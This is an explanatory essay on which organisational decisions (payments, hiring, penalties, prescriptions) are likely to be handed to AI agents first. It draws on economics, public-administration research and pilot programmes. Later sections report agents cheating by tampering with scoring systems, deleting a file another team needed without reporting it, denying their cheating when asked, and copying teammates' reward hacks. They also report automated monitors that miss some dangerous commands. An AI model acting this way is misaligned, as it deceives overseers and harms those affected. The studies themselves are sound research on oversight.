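# Which kinds of organisational authority will be delegated to AI agents first, and why

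## What it means to give an AI agent authority

Delegating authority to an AI agent means letting software make decisions that an employee or official used to make for a firm or public body. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, such as making payments, sending messages or filing documents, rather than only giving advice. Earlier business software mostly produced forecasts and recommendations. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026), a study of supply chains, describes newer systems that start actions and carry out operational tasks themselves. One of its examples is Pactum AI, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for large firms such as Walmart.

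Three kinds of organisational authority are useful to compare. Spending authority is the power to commit the organisation's money, such as by approving an invoice or choosing a supplier. Authority over hiring and firing is the power to decide who is interviewed, offered a job or dismissed. Enforcement authority is the power to identify suspected rule-breakers and penalise them. Granting or denying public benefits belongs with enforcement, because an official who stops a disability payment uses the state's power against a particular person, much as one who issues a fine does.

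Organisations will delegate this authority to agents in stages. The order depends on how much judgement a decision needs, how much harm a mistake would do and to whom, who takes the blame, whether people accept a machine's decision, and what the law requires. Working out that order first requires knowing when an agent has authority over a decision, and a signature on a form is a poor guide to that.

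### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

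An office manager might ask an assistant to find a restaurant for the staff dinner. The assistant looks at forty places and suggests three. The manager picks one and signs the booking, so she has the formal authority. But the assistant has already ruled out the other thirty-seven, and she does not know whether she would have preferred one of them.

Aghion and Tirole trace the split to information. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out, and each can spend effort on finding out which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. An uninformed one approves the proposal, because some of the possible projects are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse. Her expected payoff is

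*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of her own checking

where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project and *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a manager looks properly into one case in ten and that her software has a proposal ready in 95% of cases. The software then effectively settles 0.9 × 0.95 of the cases, or about 86%, although the manager signs all of them.

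In the model, rubber-stamping is the best she can do with what she knows. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control downwards in this way. An AI agent can easily create both, since it can prepare proposals far faster than a person can read them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe the same problem as one of "span of control", or how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

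The model is less useful for explaining why a superior would deliberately give formal authority to an AI agent. Aghion and Tirole's two main reasons are that a subordinate who cannot be overruled will work harder to gather information and will be more willing to take the job. Software needs neither inducement. Delegating would still save the superior time, but she can get much of that benefit while keeping the formal right to decide. This suggests that real authority will often pass to agents well before anyone changes the formal rules. The gap between the two parties' aims, which *α* measures, is still relevant to AI. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but point out that a badly specified objective can also lead an agent to do something other than what its user wanted.

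Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to the language models that companies buy for decision support. Such a system may sort incoming cases, suggest courses of action and summarise long documents. Park argues that if it supplies both the options and the description of their trade-offs, it can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

The options also have limits that the buyer did not choose. Park ran 20 two-option business scenarios through several models, including versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training (the stage at which a developer steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty). The later version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence on why is indirect because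 their makers do not release the earlier versions. The scenarios were constructed, not live business decisions, but the results give some support to Park's idea of "stacked delegation", in which a manager relies on a system whose boundaries a vendor has set, so part of the real authority ends up outside the organisation.

### The stages of a decision and the test for delegation

Real authority can enter a decision at several points, so it helps to take the decision apart. Most organisational decisions go through six stages.

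| Stage | Paying an invoice | Rejecting a job applicant | Penalising a taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the case | Pick the invoices that need a closer look | Pick the applications to read | Pick the returns to audit |
| Gather facts | Match the invoice to the order and delivery | Extract the work history, run a test | Compare the return with other records |
| Recommend | Propose payment or a query | Score or rank the applicant | Propose a finding and a penalty |
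| Decide | Approve the payment | Reject | Impose the penalty |
| Carry out | Send the money | Send the letter | Issue the notice and collect |
| Review | Audit past payments | Check past rejections for errors | Hear an appeal |

An agent has delegated authority over a decision when its choice takes effect without a person approving that case first. The alternative is case-by-case approval, often called having a human in the loop. After-the-fact review, in which a person checks all or some of the agent's actions later, still counts as delegation because the actions take effect before the review. For example, an applicant may receive a rejection letter before anyone checks the agent's decision.

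The test allows for limits. A company that lets an agent pay any invoice under $500 has delegated only those payments. The test also covers choices that people tend not to think of as decisions. Suppose an agent ranks 400 applications and a recruiter reads the top 40. The process appears to have a human in the loop because the recruiter approves every invitation to interview. But nobody approved leaving the other 360 applications unread, so the agent's ranking was final for those applicants. Triage, the choice of which cases get attention, can therefore be a delegated decision even when a person makes every later choice.

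The test misses cases where a manager clicks "approve" on everything. Under the test, she has delegated nothing, but the agent has real authority over the result. There is an oversight gap when no effective check covers such a decision, and some of the most important gaps may be in processes that formally require a person's approval.

Authority is also different from autonomy. Trumpler and colleagues use "authority" to mean which decisions an agent may make, and "autonomy" to mean how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that spends six hours researching suppliers alone and then hands over a report has a good deal of autonomy but no authority to buy anything. An agent with permission to reorder stock has authority but little autonomy if it consults a buyer before each order.

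More autonomy does not mean better work either. Trumpler and colleagues had agents play the beer distribution game, a standard supply chain simulation, and found only a weak link between the agents' autonomy and the simulated companies' costs. Companies further up the chain did better with more autonomous agents, while those nearer the customer did worse. A vendor's claim that its agent can work alone for a day is therefore weak evidence about which decisions an organisation will delegate to it.

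### A prescription in three stages

An organisation can give an AI agent authority gradually. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats authority as a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the organisation follows its established process, at 1 it follows the AI's recommendation, and in between it blends the two. In the paper's simulations, a policy that adjusted the weight as evidence came in scored best overall, but a simpler rule that moved back towards the established process did better when the AI was persistently poor. Blending works for dividing an investment portfolio, but not for accepting or rejecting a job application. For yes-or-no decisions like this, an organisation can instead change how many cases a person checks, and whether the check comes before or after the decision takes effect.

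Utah began an experiment of this kind in October 2026. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if that field's regulator agrees. Under such an agreement, Nolla Health, a New York company, offers an app that issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system selects from pre-approved treatments. It handles only adults with milder acne and prescribes only creams and other topical medicines.

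*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third, physicians routinely check only a sample.

Published accounts differ on the review process. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one physician approves each prescription in the first stage, reviews are daily in the second, and sampling is weekly in the final stage. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians approve each early prescription and second-stage reviews are at least weekly, followed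 by a monthly check of 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

On either account, delegation happens between the first stage and the second. The patients, medicines and software can all stay the same. No one could tell from the prescriptions alone when the physician stopped deciding, because every prescription in Utah's pilots is issued under the licence of a supervising physician, who remains the prescriber of record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

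ABC News reports that, to move up a stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. A high agreement rate is reasonable evidence that the system works, but it is harder to interpret than it seems, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In that pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar sequence of stages, in which physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

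Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Doctronic's co-founder said that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

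These figures fit two situations. The physicians may have known enough to judge each case and simply agreed, in which case they had real as well as formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. Or they may have had little to go on beyond the file in front of them. The requests for more information suggest that they weren't just agreeing automatically. But they were judging facts that the system had collected, so some real authority had probably moved to it during fact-gathering, before the state had delegated anything.

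The handover is also reversible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla permission for twelve months, and the office can end its agreements at any time. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance.

### Why the unit is the single decision

Utah set a path for letting an AI system choose which topical treatment to start for an adult with mild acne, but left severe acne and oral medicines with physicians. The Doctronic system may renew a prescription but may not change the dose. It was originally to advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah later divided Doctronic's authority further by having each group of medicines advance separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group.

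Companies divided authority this way long before AI. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders usually leave wide powers to directors while keeping formal authority over a few matters, such as mergers and the election of the board. A forecast that "human resources" or "tax enforcement" will go to AI agents by some date groups together decisions that have little in common. An employer might let an agent schedule interviews this year and reject applicants next year, but never let it dismiss anyone. It would be hard to tell whether such a forecast had come true, but an outsider could check whether an agent can reject an applicant before a person has seen the application.

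Ranking decisions one at a time misses how small decisions add up. An agent that chooses the cases, collects the facts and writes the recommendations may control most of what a department does, even if each step looks minor and a person still makes the final decision. Trumpler and colleagues attribute the most influence to agents that coordinate the work of others by allocating tasks and scheduling them. An organisation could give an agent that role without formally giving it the power to pay, reject or fine anyone.

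## How much judgement a decision needs and what a mistake costs

Discretion is the room a decision-maker has to choose among several permissible outcomes. A clerk has almost none when the law fixes a parking fine at $60. Recruiters have a great deal, since two experienced recruiters can disagree about the same application without either breaking a rule. Organisations have been giving low-discretion decisions to computers for decades, and public administration researchers have studied this shift because it changes how governments treat citizens.

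### How discretion moved from officials to system designers

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of discretion in government in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive or pay. Written rules do not anticipate every case, and officials lack the time to examine each one fully, so they develop routines for coping. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy. A law may require employable welfare applicants to look for work, for example, but the official decides who is employable. Lipsky wrote that public services need human judgement "that cannot be programmed" (quoted in de Boer and Raaphorst, *Automation and discretion*, 2021).

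Dutch agencies later programmed much of the judgement that officials once exercised. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened with student grants. At first, officials knew most of their applicants and had wide freedom to decide how much each got. They could give a woman less than a man on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

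The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step required standard inputs from the step before it, so the agency standardised its assessments, and then the information it collected for them. By the early 1980s officials still had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over each grant, but they had lost real authority, because in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. They lost formal authority too when a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail and the computer began to decide applications without them. After that, a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

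Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later take the circumstances into account. The Netherlands then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, with fixed fines. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency's computers used the data to issue fines that no official had looked at. A prosecutor could previously reduce the fine if a driver showed that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

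How much judgement a decision needs is therefore partly a choice. The Dutch government removed most of the judgement from punishing speeding drivers by rewriting the law. A company does the same when it replaces "reasonable travel expenses" with a limit of $200 a night. An organisation that badly wants to automate a decision can simplify it first, and forecasts leave this out when they treat the discretion each decision needs as fixed.

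Bovens and Zouridis call an agency "screen-level" when officials still handle cases but a computer steers most of what they do. It becomes "system-level" when software decides the routine cases and officials handle only complaints and objections. Discretion then lies mainly with the people who turn the law into software. They decide how the system will treat a vague term such as "income", and their choice applies to every applicant. In the student finance system, an administrative court later rejected the way the designers had translated the rules on travel expenses. With an AI agent, the developer of the underlying model also makes some of these choices, as in Park's stacked delegation.

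According to Bovens and Zouridis, the change comes most easily where the law has an if/then structure and one central organisation handles many similar cases. It also needs a coalition of legal experts and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency. Dutch tax and benefits offices fit this description. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Officials handled the rest, including cases with signs of fraud.

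Zouridis and colleagues limit their argument to large agencies that process routine cases, and make no claim about more traditional street-level work such as policing, teaching or judging. They also cite later research that qualifies the original thesis. Some inspectors found ways to protect their discretion from the software, and officials can still influence the outcome of a case through the facts they enter.

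### Which tasks suit artificial discretion

*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) uses "artificial discretion" to mean AI that supports or takes over the discretion of officials. It compares this with human discretion across tasks that are more or less specific and settings that are more or less complex. Machines are best suited to what the paper calls deterministic tasks, where a few rules are enough to reach an accurate decision. Nondeterministic tasks involve competing values, or too much or too little information, so they may have no single best answer.

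AI is expected to handle more cases, at lower cost and sometimes with better quality, but there are concerns about whether it is fair, whether managers can control it, and whether it is politically acceptable. So it may be unwise for an agency to give AI a task even when AI can do it.

Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) apply the idea to two very different activities, health insurance auditing and policing. An auditor looking for improper payments compares a large number of claims with written rules and can return to doubtful ones later. A police officer at a roadside may have a minute to decide whether a driver is dangerous, and much of the relevant information never reaches a database. Bullock and colleagues do not find that discretion consistently falls as an organisation becomes more automated, but they think AI may speed up the move to system-level bureaucracy, even in organisations that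 resisted earlier technology.

More recent evidence gives a similar ordering. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. Officials lost the most discretion in highly standardised fields such as labour market services, and the least in policing. Welfare offices and courts kept more human involvement than labour market services did. The evidence for this comparison is limited, however, because four of the studies covered the labour market and only one covered policing.

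De Boer and Raaphorst tested the effect on individual officials by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, which was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered their observations, INSPECT generated a verdict that could include a fine, and an inspector who wanted to depart from the verdict needed a supervisor's permission. Inspectors who used the system reported slightly less freedom and a slightly stricter style of enforcement. They were also slightly more attentive to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors, although de Boer and Raaphorst had predicted the opposite. The survey found no clear difference in how far inspectors explained the rules or weighed mitigating circumstances.

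This is only weak evidence that software narrows discretion. Only 82 of the inspectors used INSPECT, the effects were small, and the results on freedom and on others' opinions were significant only at the 10% level. The survey was carried out only once, so it cannot show that the system caused the differences. The responsible minister cancelled INSPECT a few months later because of its cost and poor project management.

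Most of this research concerns software that applies fixed rules. AI agents weaken one of its main assumptions, that someone must write an if/then rule for every situation before software can respond to it. An agent could read a driver's letter about a missing road sign, look at photographs of the road and propose a lower fine. Lipsky's claim that machines cannot substitute for this kind of judgement is much weaker than it was in 1980.

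Decisions that need judgement are harder to check. An organisation can calculate an agent's error rate when each case has one right answer, but when several outcomes are permissible, two reviewers may disagree about whether the agent made a mistake. Organisations will probably delegate these decisions to agents later than routine ones, mainly because it will be hard to establish that the agent is good enough.

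### Ambiguity and risk in firms

Companies face a similar question with fewer legal constraints. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open, so it is closely related to discretion. Risk is how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

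| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | MIT CISR's advice | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, while a person monitors patterns | Dividing customers into groups for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Set limits in advance and have people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let staff experiment with AI and judge the output | Drafting ideas for a campaign |
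| Strategic | High | High | Keep people in charge and use AI for analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that limit to work out what AI agents could do in customer service. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. The company could delegate this work despite the high risk because it could define clearly what counted as a mistake and introduce each agent to a small group of customers first.

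One NZ's practice doesn't always follow the matrix. Marketing staff still review the customer groups that an agent creates before they launch a campaign, although this is a typical routine decision. The company is also developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, and it has gradually automated more of its network management, which is in the category where people are supposed to lead. The order of delegation seems to depend on trust in the particular agent and the potential savings, as well as on ambiguity and risk.

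MIT CISR based the matrix on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The briefing is better evidence of how managers think about delegation than of what works, because executives have reasons to describe their own projects favourably and the briefing does not compare the results of companies that followed the advice with those of companies that did not. Nine companies also cannot show what is typical.

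The definition of a high-risk decision shows what managers tend to count as risk. It refers to financial, operational or reputational damage, which are mostly losses to the company. A job applicant whom the company wrongly rejects may suffer a large loss that the definition doesn't cover.

### When approval is worth its cost

Suppose an agent makes an error in a fraction *p* of cases, and each error causes a loss *L*. The organisation can later undo a share *s* of that loss, for example by recovering an overpayment. If nobody checks the agent's work, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*).

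Now suppose the organisation requires case-by-case approval. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, so approval prevents an expected loss of *d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*). Reviewing one case costs *r*, including the reviewer's time and any cost of delay. Approval is therefore worth having when

*d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) > *r*

The three cases below use invented numbers. The job applicant appears twice, once with only the employer's loss from a wrongful rejection counted and once with only the applicant's.

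| Invented case | *p* | *d* | *L* | *s* | Loss prevented per review | *r* | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 invoice | 1% | 50% | $200 | 80% | $0.20 | $3 | No |
| $20,000 penalty | 1% | 50% | $20,000 | 20% | $80 | $30 | Yes |
| Rejected applicant, employer's loss | 5% | 50% | $100 | 0 | $2.50 | $5 | No |
| Rejected applicant, applicant's loss | 5% | 50% | $5,000 | 0 | $125 | $5 | Yes |

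For the invoice, the company would spend $3 on review to save 20 cents. With the same rates and review cost, approval would be worth its cost from $3,000. Spending limits are a convenient way to delegate partly because the amount at stake is printed on the invoice, so software can send the large ones to a person. For the penalty, approval is worth its cost from $7,500. If review cost the same as for an invoice, instead of ten times as much, the penalty's threshold would be lower than the invoice's, because a wrongly penalised taxpayer gets back much less of the loss than a company that has overpaid a regular supplier.

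The job applicant is the most troubling case. An employer that wrongly rejects a good candidate usually loses little, because it has other good candidates, but the candidate might lose several months' pay. Neither is likely to discover the mistake, so the example treats the whole loss as permanent. The agent, the reviewer and the error rate are the same in both rows, but the employer will keep the review only if it counts the applicant's loss.

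This suggests that organisations will tend to delegate some adverse decisions too early, especially those that affect outsiders. The same can happen in a benefits agency, because the claimant bears most of the loss when the agency wrongly stops a payment. Appeals, legal liability and public blame can shift some of that loss back to the organisation, which raises the *L* that managers take into account.

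A decision that needs more judgement may have a higher error rate, which makes review more valuable, but it also takes longer to review, and the reviewer is less likely to recognise an error. A recruiter can check in seconds whether an applicant has a required licence, but might need half an hour to judge whether the agent was right to call someone's experience weak. An organisation that considered only cost could end up with the least human review in the cases where people disagree most about the right answer.

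The formula compares approval with no check at all. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards falls between the two and takes less work than approval. It works well when errors are reversible and someone finds them in time, as with most overpayments. It helps a wrongly rejected job applicant much less if the employer has already filled the job.

### What reviewers catch and how often they look

The invented cases assume that reviewers catch half of all errors. The best recent measurement is far lower, although it comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous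 command replaced an ordinary one in the request for approval. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The share who did so fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each extra request may therefore make the reviewer worse at handling the next one, so *d* depends on how many cases an organisation sends to the same person.

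If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, approval is no longer worth its cost for the $20,000 penalty, because it prevents an expected loss of about $22 per case and costs $30. Without a check, the agent's errors would still cost an average of $160 per case, so the calculation supports improving the check, perhaps by giving each reviewer fewer cases, rather than trusting the agent.

Anthropic's solution was a second AI system that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 the company made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. This is a large transfer under the test for delegated authority. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that constant requests for approval do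 not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to other work, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers were not protecting their own projects. An official who considers one penalty with the file open may be much more careful than a programmer who wants to get on with a task. Anthropic's usage data give some support for this. Users rejected only 3% of requests to approve individual actions, but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. People seem to exercise more judgement when they have something substantial to assess.

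Many users had already stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. By that summer, 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

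Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. This is an encouraging form of oversight for software, where a developer can often see a problem and reverse it. It would be harder to use for screening job applicants, because a mistaken rejection produces no failed test or error message.

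The February study also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, whereas under the matrix of ambiguity and risk, complex tasks should have more human involvement. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. If the pattern holds in other fields, long, complex tasks could lose case-by-case approval before some simple ones do.

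Developers who let an agent act without approval are also mostly risking their own work. Their willingness to do so is useful evidence about spending and other internal decisions, where the organisation bears the loss, but much weaker evidence about how carefully people will supervise an agent whose mistakes harm someone else.

### How often agents go wrong

AI agents have no single error rate, because the rate depends on the model, the task and what counts as an error. One way to estimate it is to measure how often an agent agrees with experts, as in Utah's prescription pilots, but this assumes the experts are right. Several groups have measured how often agents cheat, which is a narrower measure.

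The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating included tampering with the system that scored the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

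Cheating rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each cheated in 4.1% of runs. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict how often it cheats, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

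These rates can't be used as *p* for paying invoices or screening applicants, because they leave out honest mistakes and a company's own tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. The differences between models still matter, because approval in the invoice example becomes worthwhile once the error rate passes 15%. If models' error rates in practice varied as much as these cheating rates do, the same company could sensibly let one model pay small invoices alone and require approval for another. It would also have to measure error rates again whenever it changed models.

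Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a poor substitute for checking. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary of a case may therefore catch fewer errors than one who looks at the underlying records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do and also used some deception. The catalogue shows what can happen, but it does not measure how often.

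Most mistakes may be fairly easy to fix. Anthropic's February study classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about agents and grades them by harm. Of 3,607 reports, about 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17.1% were hard to recover from, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are unlikely to report mistakes they never notice. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of files. Organisations will probably be able to undo a smaller share of losses when agents start to reject or fine people.

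Errors may also come in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still went on to cheat.

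An average error rate does not show this kind of risk. A 1% error rate could mean one bad payment in every hundred, or no bad payments for months and then thousands in a week. The expected loss is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt a small company, and a short trial would probably miss it. Dutch system designers created a similar risk when they replaced many officials' separate judgements with one interpretation of the law. Clustered errors can be easier to find in a later review, because a single mistake in a sample can lead the reviewer to all the others. In Vaid's experiments, though, rejecting one agent's cheat did not stop other agents from copying it, so the reviewer would also have to remove the bad example from the agents' shared records.

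## Who is blamed when an AI agent gets it wrong

An employer that counts only its own losses may decide that reviewing rejections isn't worth the money, because mistaken rejections mostly harm the applicant. Blame can change this because it falls on particular people. A manager who could lose her job over a scandal has reason to care about mistakes that cost her employer very little. She might keep a sensitive decision for herself, or she might try to hand it off.

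### Two predictions about blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One strategy he described is to "pass the buck" by making someone else decide. Weaver later wrote a book about indexation, which uses a formula to adjust benefits as prices change, so politicians no longer have to vote on each adjustment.

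Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, applied similar ideas to officials and managers in *The Blame Game* (2011). One method he describes for avoiding blame is to hand an awkward decision to another body, such as a contractor, which then takes the criticism. Another is to follow a fixed procedure so closely that nobody appears to have exercised any judgement. An AI agent bought from a vendor offers both. If these methods work, organisations have a reason to delegate unpopular decisions, such as rejections, denials and fines, to AI agents early.

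The opposite prediction starts from the fact that nobody can punish software. An agent has no salary or career to lose, so people who are angry about its decision may blame whoever chose to use it. Delegating would then leave a manager responsible for decisions that she did not make and may be unable to explain. She would do better to keep sensitive decisions and delegate those that nobody is likely to complain about.

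### Passing a decision to someone else

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people can shed blame by delegating to another person. In a laboratory game with four players, the first could divide a sum of money equally, choose an unfair division that favoured herself and the second player, or let the second player choose between the two. The third and fourth players could then punish the first player, the second, or both, and their punishments showed whom they held responsible.

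The second player earned the same as the first under either division, so delegating did not give the decision to a neutral party. It still shifted responsibility effectively, and Bartling and Fischbacher concluded that this can be a strong motive for delegating.

A delegate can attract blame even without the power to produce a fair result. In a version of the game reported by Oexl (2013) in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. First players who acted selfishly through this intermediary were punished less, and earned more, than those who did so directly. The intermediary was punished more than when the first player made the choice. This did not happen when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People seem to blame a delegate who appears to choose, even when no fair option is available.

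AI agents are an awkward case because they choose among options, but many people think of software as carrying out instructions. There is less evidence on machine delegates. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), people who delegated to a machine avoided punishment more easily than people who delegated to another person. This supports the first prediction, at least when the machine acts alone.

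Delegating to a machine may also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents in tasks where they could gain by cheating. Requests for cheating increased when people did not have to tell the machine exactly what to do. Managers often give an AI agent a goal and leave the method open. A manager who tells an agent to reduce overdue debts, for example, never has to tell it to mislead a customer. The experiment did not measure how much others would blame the manager, but it suggests that people can find it easier to delegate a dishonest decision to an agent when they don't have to order it explicitly.

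### Judges who follow or overrule an algorithm

Most organisations that use AI for serious decisions still have a person make the final choice. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether a machine's advice protects that person from blame. Representative samples of Americans read about a judge who must decide whether to jail a repeat drunk driver. The judge grants probation, and the driver later kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. The judge decides alone in one version, and in the others follows or overrules advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, or both.

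The first study combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Respondents rated their blame of the judge from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge who decided alone, they blamed the judge more by about 9% of the scale when the algorithm recommended probation and the judge agreed, and by about 6% when it recommended prison and the judge overruled it. Ozer and colleagues had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects.

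These differences were small and did not affect whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second study, of 1,423 people, Ozer and colleagues found no significant average difference between a judge who decided alone and one who followed or overruled an algorithm. The results suggest that an algorithm's advice does not protect a judge from blame, but they are weak evidence that following it increases that blame.

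Blame also varied with respondents' trust in experts, which the averages don't show. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than people with the least, but they assigned about 17% less when the judge followed it. Following an algorithm may therefore give an official some protection from blame, but only with an audience that trusts experts.

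Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up part of the job. One comment about judges was that "they hold the office". In the second study, the view that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement accounted for about two-thirds of the small effect of agreeing with the algorithm, although Ozer and colleagues warn that this result is not very robust.

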